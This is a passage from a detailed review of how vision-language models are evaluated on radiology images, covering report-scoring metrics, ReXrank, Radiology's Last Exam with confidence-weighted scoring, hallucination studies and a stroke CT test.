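Grading by hand is slow. In the Korean emergency department study, each grader marked 2,868 reports to assess only five models. Larger comparisons therefore use software for the marking. In some tests, the software compares the model's text with a radiologist's reference report on the same image. In others, researchers already know what the image shows, often from a CT scan, and count how often the model's text mentions it.

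Comparing two texts cannot show whether either matches the image, so automatic scoring treats the reference as the truth even when it is incomplete. If the Korean radiologists' reports were the reference, for example, the scoring would count a model's correct descriptions of the 89 nodules and masses they left out as false findings.

### Three ways to score a report

Suppose the reference report reads "Large right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." and a model generates "No right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." The model's report wrongly rules out the pneumothorax, which may need immediate treatment, and is correct only about the effusion.

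**BLEU**, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. A common version, BLEU-2, uses single words and pairs of words:

BLEU-2 = brevity penalty × √(share of words matched × share of pairs matched)

Five of the output's six words match the reference. The second "no" does not count because the reference has only one. Four of the output's five pairs of adjacent words also match. The texts are equally long, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the score is √(5/6 × 4/5), or 0.82 out of 1.

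**RadGraph F1** compares the findings in the two reports. A trained program picks out the entities in each report and labels each one as a body part or as an observation that is present, absent or uncertain. It also records relations between them, such as "large" modifying "pneumothorax". *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) sets out the calculation:

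F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (items in the reference + items in the output)

RadGraph F1 = ½ × (F1 for entities + F1 for relations)

When labelled by hand, the reference report has five entities (large, right, pneumothorax, pleural, effusion) and the output has four. "Right", "pleural" and "effusion" match. "Pneumothorax" does not, because it is labelled present in one report and absent in the other. The F1 for entities is therefore 6/9, or 0.67. The reference has three relations and the output has two, with one match, so the F1 for relations is 0.4 and the average of the two F1 scores is 0.53.

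**GREEN** uses a language model as the grader. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a small model on 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports that GPT-4 had already marked. The grader looks for six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make, and the omission of one that it does. The score is:

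GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

The example has one match (no effusion) and one significant error (the missed pneumothorax), so it should score 0.5.

A correct report in different words shows how much the choice of score matters.

| Output | BLEU-2 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." (dangerously wrong) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
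| "There is a sizeable pneumothorax on the right, without effusion." (correct) | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |

BLEU scores the dangerous report far higher than the correct one, and RadGraph F1 doesn't distinguish between them. A variant of RadGraph F1 from *Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies* (2022) does worse, scoring the wrong report 0.67 and the correct one 0.44. GREEN ranks them correctly, but it still gives half the maximum score to a report that could lead to a patient's death, because a correct "no effusion" counts as much as a missed pneumothorax.

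Over many reports, the scores follow radiologists' opinions to some extent. Six radiologists counted the errors in 200 generated reports on 50 patients. Ostmeier and colleagues reported that GREEN's correlation with those counts was 0.63 and RadGraph F1's was 0.47, while the radiologists' correlations with each other ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. GREEN is therefore reasonable for comparing averages, but not for deciding whether a particular report is safe.

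Reversed findings occur in practice. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, ran RadVLM, an open research model for chest X-rays, on 3,000 studies. A radiologist checked 100 of them and found a reversed negation or level of certainty in about five and a finding on the wrong side in about six. Across the full set, how closely the model's summary resembled the radiologist's in meaning correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well the detailed findings matched.

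Some newer scoring methods give no credit for contradictions. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each report into single statements and never matches two that cannot both be true. It scored a reworded report higher than one with the opposite meaning in 597 of 599 tests. The tests used deliberately altered reports, and those alterations are probably easier to judge than a model's own mistakes.

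### ReXrank: 24 models on 10,000 studies

The largest comparison of this kind is ReXrank, a public competition in writing chest X-ray reports. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) scored 24 models on 10,000 private studies from 67 American institutions. All except GPT-4Vision (GPT-4V) were specialised models, mostly research ones.

They also estimated how many reports had no significant error, and how many had no actionable error, which is a stricter standard.

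| Model | Abnormal X-rays: no significant error, % | Abnormal X-rays: no actionable error, % | Normal X-rays: no significant error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 43.3 | 11.7 | 89.0 |
| CXRMate-ED | 43.1 | 13.0 | not given |
| MAIRA-2 | 42.0 | 10.8 | 92.0 |
| MoERad-IU | 38.1 | not given | 90.2 |

The 43% of reports described as "error-free" in the paper's abstract are free only of significant errors. Even the best models produced a report with no errors at all for only about one in eight abnormal X-rays, while most models did so for 60% to 75% of normal ones.

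As with the clinicians' gradings, the overall result therefore depends on the mix of patients. At MedVersa's rates, about 80% of reports would be free of significant errors at a clinic where 80% of X-rays are normal, compared with about 52% at a hospital where only 20% are normal.

The rankings depend just as much on which score is used. MoERad-IU came first of the 24 models on both BLEU and RadGraph F1 but 11th on GREEN. GPT-4V came 23rd on BLEU and 17th on RadGraph F1, but 10th on GREEN, ahead of 14 specialised models. It came 22nd on FineRadScore, in which a language model corrects the report line by line and rates how serious each correction is.

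Rankings also changed from one hospital to another. MedVersa came first at several sites and between 17th and 20th at three others. Some of this variation may be due to local writing habits. Many reference reports also mention earlier scans, which Zhang and colleagues did not consistently supply, so a model could lose marks for omitting a comparison it had no way to make.

### Chatbots and specialised models on MIMIC-CXR

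*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares more recent general-purpose models with two specialised ones on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. Its table includes RadCliQ, which combines several other scores to predict how many errors a radiologist would count. A lower RadCliQ is better, so the table shows 1/RadCliQ to make higher better in every column.

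| Model | BLEU | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa (specialised, open) | 0.209 | 0.273 | 1.103 |
| MAIRA-2 (specialised, open) | 0.088 | 0.131 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.648 |
| GPT-5 | 0.090 | 0.140 | 0.628 |
| o3 | 0.084 | 0.135 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.558 |

MedVersa is well ahead of everything else, but MAIRA-2 is roughly level with the chatbots, so the table shows an advantage for MedVersa rather than for specialised models in general. That lead may not carry over to other hospitals. In ReXrank's private collection, MedVersa's RadGraph F1 was 0.202, against 0.187 for MAIRA-2, and Zhang and colleagues found that models generally did best on test sets from the collections they had trained on.

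GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o. This is surprising because Gu and colleagues found GPT-5 well ahead (80.9% against 66.9%) on a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* image questions, although models can answer many of those questions without the image. GPT-5 may have been no better at writing reports, or it may have worded them less like the radiologists did, and we can't tell which from these scores.

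The comparison is also less controlled than it appears in a single table, because Gu and colleagues ran most of the chatbots themselves but copied the rows for GPT-4V, MAIRA-2 and MedVersa from the ReXrank leaderboard.

### How the reference's style changes the scores

*Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much of a score comes from writing style. OpenAI's o3 rewrote reference reports in 12 ways that should not change their medical meaning, such as leaving out most of the normal findings or grouping findings by organ. Radiologists compared 480 of the rewritten reports with the originals and found a difference that could affect treatment in only six. The researchers then scored nine open specialised models against the originals and the rewrites, on four collections of chest X-rays.

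Rewriting the reference reports changed the models' rankings, even though the models' own reports stayed the same. When RadCliQ scored reports on MIMIC-CXR against the original references, the model Libra ranked first and the model CheXOne third. When the references mentioned fewer normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. CheXOne was clearly ahead of Libra in six of the 12 rewrites, Libra was clearly ahead in two, and the two models tied in the other four.

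A single difference in wording can change a model's score. Some radiologists describe the heart and the middle of the chest separately, while others write "cardiomediastinal silhouette" for both. MedVersa used "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on one collection, and MedGemma used it in 0.7%. Rewriting the reference reports to combine such terms raised MedVersa's RadCliQ score (with the sign reversed so that higher is better) by 0.07 and lowered MedGemma's by 0.13.

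GREEN was steadier on average than RadCliQ or RadGraph F1, but its score for a single report could still change drastically depending on the reference. One model's report missed a granuloma, a small scar-like spot in the lung, but described the normal findings correctly. It scored 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against one that summarised the normal findings more briefly.

Jeong and colleagues did not test chatbots. Style probably explains some of MedVersa's lead over chatbots on MIMIC-CXR, because chatbots have usually had less chance to learn how a hospital's radiologists write, but the study does not show how much. Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring each model against several equivalent references and publishing the range.

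### Testing for a finding that is known to be there

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing one finding and checking whether the report mentions it. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a Kobe University test, published in August 2026, on 247 chest X-rays. Of these, 154 showed a single nodule, confirmed by CT, and 93 showed none. The nodules averaged 17.3 mm across. Five models received a prompt that asked for a concise report and did not mention nodules, while CheXpert Plus, a research model, received no written prompt. Two radiologists then checked whether each output reported a nodule.

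LLaVA-Rad, an open specialised model, had the highest sensitivity, at 27%. The results look even worse when compared with those for the nodule-free X-rays (the counts were calculated from the published percentages).

| Model | Reported a nodule when there was one (154 X-rays) | Reported a nodule when there was none (93 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 (27.3%) | 27 (29.0%) |
| RadVLM | 17 (11.0%) | 0 |
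| Qwen3-VL (general-purpose, open) | 12 (7.8%) | 11 (11.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (6.5%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| MedGemma | 8 (5.2%) | 0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |

LLaVA-Rad reported nodules about as often in patients without one as in patients with one, so its 27% is no evidence that it could detect them. The same is true of GPT-4o-mini. Only RadVLM and MedGemma reported nodules more often in patients who had them. Both were right every time they reported one, but they missed about nine in ten or more.

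Nodules are hard to see on X-rays, and the study did not compare the models with human readers. The study's preprint, *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, reports that models found obvious nodules most often and subtle ones rarely. Asking directly about nodules might have raised sensitivity, but that would have tested question answering, not report generation. The only commercial chatbot model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old.

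Larger chatbots show a similar weakness with pneumothorax, a more urgent finding. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. All three had high specificity but low sensitivity, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. A doctor should therefore look promptly when one of them reports a pneumothorax, but should not be reassured when it reports none.

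### Lesions on CT

CT adds the problem of location. *CT-Bench* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20,335 lesions from 7,795 CT studies. Each lesion has a written description taken from hospital records and a box marking its position.

In a sample case, the scan shows a nodule in the lower lobe of the left lung. GPT-4V and Gemini both placed it in the right lung. LLaVA-Med described a large mass in the right lung, and RadFM, another open medical model, described several nodules, the largest on the right. CT slices conventionally show the patient's left side on the right of the picture, which may explain the mistake. After fine-tuning on images with marked lesions, RadFM gave the correct description, "Left lower lobe nodule". Dragonfly, a medical model that had not been fine-tuned on this collection, also identified the correct side.

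The average scores also improved, which is stronger evidence than a single case. RadFM's score for matching words rose from 0.078 to 0.245 after training with the boxes. Training without them raised it from 0.071 to 0.226, so most of the gain came from the descriptions rather than the boxes. Some of the gain must also come from learning to write in the short style of the references. In ordinary use, a box is available only if someone has already found the lesion.

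Fine-tuning also lowered some scores. RadFM, fine-tuned only to describe lesions, scored zero on every multiple-choice task in the same benchmark. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. The drop was small, since it had scored only 15% before fine-tuning.

Newer models do better on some scans, but neither general-purpose nor specialised models are consistently ahead. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* used multiple-choice questions on cancer scans. The larger MedGemma, a specialised model, was the most accurate on liver CT. On one set of brain MRI questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81%, while MedGemma scored 47%, lower than every general-purpose model tested.

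### Harrison.Rad 1.5 against three chatbots

Harrison.ai compared its own Harrison.Rad 1.5 with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in a report released in July 2026. The main test imitated part of the examination for British radiologists. It had 16 papers, each with 25 abnormal X-rays, and the model could earn up to five marks for describing each X-ray. Mall and colleagues also set multiple-choice questions.

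| Test | Harrison.Rad 1.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock examination, median mark out of 125 | 73.5 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 |
| Mock examination papers passed, % | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple choice: diagnosis, % correct | 82.0 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 59.9 |
| Multiple choice: normal or abnormal, % correct | 82.8 | 70.6 | 66.2 | 56.6 |
| Multiple choice: which side, % correct | 85.4 | 88.2 | 80.0 | 77.3 |

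A version that can also use the company's other models passed 62.5% of the papers. The company attributes the results to radiology-specific training. Medical training alone was evidently not enough, since MedGemma's larger version had a median of 18 marks, below all three chatbots.

Harrison.ai built its own examination because the real one is not public, and a language model marked the answers. The average pass mark was 73.2. The company's radiologists would have set the pass mark at about half the marks, but the chatbots' median scores were below that too.

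Unequal settings put two of the chatbots at a disadvantage. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, so it had to answer without working through the case first. Claude could write at most 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), while GPT-5.4 and Gemini had 512 and Harrison.Rad 1.5 had 300. One of the Harrison.Rad sample reports in the paper is 118 words long, so it would have been cut off at Claude's limit and lost marks for any findings after that point.

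These limits matter most in the written examination, where the gap is also largest. On multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5.4 scored 77.5% even without reasoning, close to Harrison.Rad 1.5's 79.0%. But Claude also did poorly on multiple choice, where a short answer should be enough, so the limits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a sample case where Claude wrote at length, it mistook a broken scaphoid (a small bone in the wrist) for a broken forearm. The other two chatbots also missed the fracture, but Harrison.ai chose the case, so it may not be representative.

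The company also supplied its own way of scoring written reports, and its reasons are sound. It gives the example of "Cervical spondylosis", a correct answer that scored 0 on both BLEU and RadGraph F1. But its choice of score affects who wins. On ReXGradient, the chest X-ray collection behind ReXrank, it compared only specialised models:

| Score | Harrison.Rad 1.5 with other models | MedGemma, smaller version | CheXOne, reasoning version |
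|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.142 | 0.208 | 0.238 |
| Harrison.ai's automatic score, % | 43.1 | 50.5 | 47.1 |
| Harrison.ai's score with a language model as judge, % | 73.0 | 61.0 | 65.0 |

Mall and colleagues consider the last row the most reliable because their automatic score works badly on heavily structured references. They may be right, but it is also the only row in which their own system comes first. On a smaller set of written questions, GPT-5.4 led on the automatic score by 78.3% to 73.9%, but they warn against ranking the systems on these results because only 69 cases were left. Researchers outside the company would need to repeat the examination with reasoning switched on and equal length limits to show how much of the gap is real.

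## Tests on difficult radiology cases that also measure confidence

Harrison.ai wrote and marked the examination in which its own model beat three chatbots. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, which does not help develop the models it tests, runs a harder examination called Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE. The first version, released in September 2025, compared chatbots with doctors on accuracy alone. The second, from the summer of 2026, added medical models and also scored how confident each answer was.

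### Fifty hard cases

Radiologists and trainees from several institutions sent in cases for version 1, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT images, 13 X-rays and 13 MRI images. Each case had to be difficult and have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from a single image. The lab has never published the images, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

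In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots to name the most specific diagnosis for each image, with no clinical history. The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary websites, as a trainee or patient would, with reasoning switched on, and ran every case three times. Graders who did not know whose answer they were marking gave one mark for an exact diagnosis and half a mark for a partly correct one.

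| Reader | Accuracy, % | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83 | 75 to 90 |
| Trainees | 45 | 39 to 52 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 20 to 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 19 to 39 |
| o3 | 23 | 14 to 33 |
| Grok-4 | 12 | 6 to 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0 to 3 |

Fifty cases are enough to show that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both far behind the radiologists, but too few to tell which model was better. The paper's breakdown by type of scan is unreliable, because it puts the trainees above 50% on each of X-ray, CT and MRI, which is impossible if they averaged 45% overall.

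Longer reasoning barely changed GPT-5's score. Through OpenAI's developer interface, the model scored 25% on its low-effort setting, taking about 10 seconds a case, and 26% on high effort, taking about 66 seconds. The most likely explanation is that it often missed the abnormality, so reasoning for longer couldn't help.

The chatbots' answers also changed between runs. Agreement among GPT-5's three sets of scores was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, so someone who uploads the same scan twice may get the right diagnosis only once. Claude Opus 4.1's agreement was about zero, but that figure means little for a model that got almost nothing right.

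### How GPT-5's reasoning went wrong

Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning the chatbots wrote before answering and sorted the mistakes into types. Their examples come from GPT-5, the best of the five.

| Group | Type of error | What the image showed | What GPT-5 wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Under-detection | A ureterocele: the lower end of the left ureter, the tube from the kidney, ballooning into the bladder | Nothing about the ballooning |
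| Perceptual | Over-detection | Normal kidneys, in the same image | Many cysts in both kidneys, and a diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease |
| Perceptual | Mislocalisation | A parasitic cyst in the right atrium, one of the heart's chambers | A cyst somewhere in the middle of the chest |
| Interpretive | Misinterpretation | A dislocation where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade | A raised collarbone, correctly, but then a diagnosis of posterior shoulder dislocation |
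| Interpretive | Premature closure | Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain malformation | Central pontine myelinolysis, a different disease, based on one part of the brainstem |
| Communication | Findings that contradict the summary | An abnormal chest X-ray | Signs of over-inflated lungs, then "normal" |

In the ureterocele case, GPT-5 missed the real abnormality (under-detection) and described another that wasn't there (over-detection). Its diagnosis fitted that description, so a reader without the image would have had no reason to doubt it. The contradiction in the chest X-ray report is easier to catch because the reader needs only the text. However, the prompt told the models to output only the diagnosis, and someone who saw only that final line would have missed the contradiction.

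The taxonomy also includes four biases that can contribute to any of these errors. One is availability bias, a pull towards common diagnoses. GPT-5 tended to label rare malformations of the lung's blood vessels as pneumonia or a clot in the lung, probably because both are common in the public images used for training. It showed another bias, anchoring, with a patient whose thigh bone had not formed properly. It first diagnosed dislocated hips, then noted signs of the right diagnosis, but went back to the first one.

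One of the biases probably came partly from the researchers' prompt, which required a single diagnosis. When a foot image showed two abnormal joins between bones, GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but reported only one.

The paper does not count how often each type occurred, so the taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. The taxonomy is also based on what the model wrote, which may not show how the model reached its answer. Datta and colleagues describe the patterns as tendencies, not established mechanisms.

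### Gemini 3 Pro passes the trainees

Two months later the lab gave the same 50 cases to Google's new model. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, report a score of 51% through the web interface, against the trainees' 45%. That score came from a single run and falls just inside the trainees' confidence interval. Three runs through the developer interface are better evidence. They scored 59%, 52% and 60%, an average of 57%. GPT-5 had scored 26% through its own developer interface at high effort, so the best chatbot score under roughly similar conditions had more than doubled.

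The lab's example is a case of appendicitis. GPT-5 had alternated between two forms of intussusception (in which one stretch of bowel slides into another), then considered Crohn's disease, and finally answered, wrongly, with intussusception of the small bowel. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix, described it as widened and full of fluid with inflamed fat around it, ruled out several conditions that look similar and gave the right answer. The researchers picked this case to show the improvement, so it does not show how often the new model reasoned this well. It does suggest that some of the gain came from better handling of the image, which extra reasoning time had not improved in GPT-5.

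Version 1 could not test whether a chatbot would admit uncertainty, because the prompt required one diagnosis with no "uncertainty statements". Every wrong answer was therefore bound to look as sure as a right one. A doctor who finds a scan baffling asks a colleague, and a chatbot that could flag the same cases would be much safer to use, even if it were no more accurate.

### Version 2.0 and the price of a wrong answer

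In the second version, which has 200 cases, the model rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer given with high confidence earns ten points, a wrong one with high confidence loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000.

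Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer is fully confident and gains one point if right or loses one if wrong. One model answers all 200 cases and gets 60% of them right. Another answers only 100 and gets 90% of those right.

| | Answers everything | Answers half |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 90 |
| Wrong | 80 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy over all 200 cases | 60% | 45% |
| Score | 40 | 80 |

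The first model would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. Under the new scoring, the second gets twice as many points, because it makes 70 fewer mistakes and a radiologist can take the 100 cases it left unanswered.

If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it on average p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points. This is positive only when p is above one half, so a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong and otherwise reply "I don't know". GPT-5 was right on 30% of cases in version 1. Leaving half marks aside, a model with that accuracy would lose points overall if it answered every case with full confidence, and would score lower than a program that always replied "I don't know".

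A break-even point of 50% is lenient for medicine. If a wrong diagnosis loses k times as many points as a right one gains, a model should answer only when p is above k/(k + 1). When k is 4, that threshold is 80%, and the first model in the table would score 120 − 320 = −200 and the second 90 − 40 = 50. The size of the penalty depends on a judgement about harm to patients, and a different judgement could change the ranking.

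The scoring is also a rough test of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at every level of confidence, a model whose answer has a 55% chance of being right scores best on average by stating the highest level. The total therefore mainly rewards a model for holding back when it is probably wrong, and is a weaker measure of whether answers rated "3" are right more often than those rated "2".

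### How the models did on version 2.0

The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Neither score can be converted directly into a percentage of cases answered correctly. A model that was fully confident in every answer would score 760 points with 138 right and 62 wrong, or with 100 right, 24 wrong and 76 cases left to a human. The second outcome would be much safer, though the score is the same. The radiologists could have scored roughly 1,000, about half the maximum, by getting 150 cases right and 50 wrong, so their score does not mean they were right half the time.

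A different model led on each of three measures. Claude Fable 5 had the best confidence-weighted score. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, and its accuracy was close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a "handover" index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it takes on and how well it passes doubtful ones to a specialist. The index is useful because a model that declined nearly every case would be safe but unhelpful.

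The best chatbot had nearly caught up on accuracy, and the larger remaining gap was in confidence. Several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. A developer could in principle fix that without making the model better at reading scans. Overconfidence matters because a confident explanation can sway the doctor who reads it.

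The medical models and the open models did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The Decoder does not name the medical models, so the result can't be attributed to a particular product and shouldn't be generalised to commercial systems such as AIRead. But a hospital might well expect models trained on medical images to be more cautious, and on this test they were less so.

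*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test on mammograms. The researchers let models answer "none of the above" and then spoiled or removed the image. Two general-purpose open models, InternVL and Qwen, chose that option much more often once the image was useless. Lingshu, a medical model, did so only when given an unrelated photograph. MedGemma hardly ever chose the option, and it never did with a useless image when the question was how suspicious the breast looked.

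Training may explain the difference. Radiology reports and medical question sets nearly always contain an answer, so a model fine-tuned on them is trained on few examples of declining to answer. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, as it apparently did when RadFM learned to describe lesions and then scored zero on multiple-choice questions. Such a model may answer even when the prompt allows it to decline. However, neither test isolates the cause, and size could also play a part because many of the open models are much smaller than the chatbots.

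Since this test, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all replaced the models it covered, with GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The lab plans to add new models as they appear. Rankings can change quickly. Anthropic's model came last in version 1, with 1%, and less than a year later another of its models had the best score on version 2.0.

### Invented findings in Aachen

RadLE scores only the diagnosis, so it does not count findings that a model makes up before reaching it. Radiologists at University Hospital RWTH Aachen in Germany counted such findings on 180 images from their own hospital, 60 each from X-ray, CT and MRI. The images were not selected for difficulty. Two radiologists picked the image from each examination that best showed the problem, so the models did not have to search a whole scan.

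In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) report giving seven models each image twice. The first prompt asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The second also gave the type of scan and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis. LLaVA-Med, an open research model, was the only specialised model tested.

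| Model | Correct, image only, % | Correct, with context, % | Hallucination, image only, % | Hallucination, with context, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 22 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13 | 33 | 84 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12 | 27 | 84 | 73 |
| Google Vision AI | 9 | 23 | 87 | 72 |
| Perplexity AI | 10 | 19 | 87 | 79 |
| LLaVA-Med | 2 | 19 | 82 | 65 |
| LLaVA | 6 | 11 | 86 | 79 |

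Across all seven models, accuracy rose from 10.6% without clinical context to 24.0% with it. Much of the improvement probably came from the text rather than the images. LLaVA-Med went from four correct diagnoses to 34 on the same 180 images. On a CT of a twisted bowel, several models switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one after reading the clinical details. The models often wrote that the patient's symptoms or age had guided them, even when those details were vague, and sometimes the context led them to change a right answer to a wrong one. Doctors use symptoms too, but the researchers did not run the same prompts without images, so they could not measure how much of the 24% depended on the images.

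The study counts two kinds of mistake as hallucinations. A fabrication is a finding that the image does not show, such as the compression fracture ChatGPT-4o described in a normal spine CT. A misidentification is an error about the type of scan or the part of the body, such as when ChatGPT-4o mistook a knee CT for an elbow CT.

Fabrications were far more common than misidentifications. They appeared in 81.4% of responses without context and 67.4% with it, while misidentifications fell from 6.8% to 2.5%. Part of the drop in misidentifications occurred because the longer prompt included the type of scan. The imbalance makes the output harder to check, because an invented fracture is less obvious than a knee described as an elbow.

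The wording of the question may have caused some of the fabrications. "What is the most likely diagnosis?" implies that something is wrong, so a model that answers it as asked has to name a problem even when the spine is healthy. But a patient who uploads a normal scan and asks what is wrong with it is asking a similar question, so the result is still relevant to how people use chatbots.

Von der Stück and colleagues also had two radiologists judge whether the findings each model described would fit its diagnosis, whether or not those findings were in the image. They did in 95.6% of cases for Gemini 2.0 and 50.6% for LLaVA. With the same prompts, Gemini was right only 36% of the time and hallucinated 43% of the time. It made fewer mistakes than LLaVA, but its mistakes were harder to spot from the text.

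The researchers ran the models between December 2024 and March 2025, and all of the models are now old. No radiologists read the same single images, so the study has no human score to compare with Gemini's 22% or 36%.

### One scan and a 20% error rate

In March 2026, a much smaller study found that GPT-5, Claude Opus and other models had an error rate of roughly 20% on "the same CT brain scans", according to AI Directory's article *Tests find general AI chatbots miss strokes on CT scans 20 percent*.

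*Not All AI is Built to Diagnose* (Campo, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave a single CT image of a stroke to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Four of the five models identified it correctly and one (20%) did not. The article comes from the New York Institute of Technology, where the study's lead author, Milan Toma, works.

That percentage describes a group of models on a single patient. It doesn't show how often any one of them would miss a stroke, because each model's error rate in the study was either 0% or 100%. Estimating that rate would require many patients. If a model caught 80 strokes out of 100, its true sensitivity would probably be between about 70% and 87%. Researchers would also need scans from people without a stroke to count false alarms.

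The model that failed did report something serious, but it labelled the stroke a haemorrhage and put it on the wrong side of the brain, so "miss" is also the wrong word. This error could be worse than reporting nothing, because doctors may treat a blocked artery with drugs that dissolve clots, and bleeding in the brain is a reason not to give them.

The study is still useful for its examples. The four models that got the diagnosis right disagreed about when the stroke had happened and which other parts of the brain it had affected. The researchers then had each model grade all the answers. One model took the damage to be old and marked the others down for calling it recent. A patient who asks a second chatbot to check the first may therefore get a confident but wrong correction.

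### Hard cases and ordinary work

A model's score on hard cases does not reliably predict how many mistakes it will make in a normal working week. In an invented department, 20 of every 1,000 scans are as hard as RadLE's. Model A gets 99% of routine scans right and 50% of hard ones, while Model B gets 90% of routine scans right and 80% of hard ones. B would score much higher on a test of hard cases, but it would make about 102 mistakes per 1,000 scans, compared with about 20 for A.

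This matters less with human readers, because a radiologist who can diagnose Joubert syndrome can nearly always recognise a broken wrist. Models are less predictable. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) compared how people and models did on 828 questions from Spain's entrance examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The correlation between question difficulty for people and for models was only 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match. The questions were multiple-choice and most did not depend on an image, so the exact figure won't carry over to radiology. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model that passes the hard cases can do the easy ones.

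*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 recent models on simple, non-medical questions that people answer without trouble, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. A hospital that reads hundreds of similar X-rays a day needs that consistency. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, which fits GPT-5's flat results on RadLE.

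The format of a test can matter as much as its difficulty. Von der Stück and colleagues cite a radiology board examination on which a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0%, above the human candidates' average of 72.9%. On RadLE, where it had to name the diagnosis unaided, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%. Neither score predicts how well it would read routine chest X-rays.

Version 1 of RadLE also leaves out several parts of a radiologist's job. Every case had a diagnosis, so the test could not measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy patient. The lack of patient history and earlier scans limited the performance of both the radiologists and the chatbots. Someone had also chosen the image in advance, and on CT, choosing it is a large part of the radiologist's work.

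*ABRA* (2026) comes closer to that work. It tested whether eight general-purpose models could operate a radiology image viewer, opening studies and recording findings. In one version of the task, the models received the correct finding and only had to enter it. In the other, they had to find it themselves. The models could operate the software but mostly could not find the lesions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 for marking lesions when it was given the answer and 0.02 when it wasn't. GPT-5.4 went from 0.98 to 0.03, and the best model without the answer, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25. The models did better at grading how suspicious a mammogram looked, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32 without help.

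## Comparisons on pathology, skin, eye and dental images

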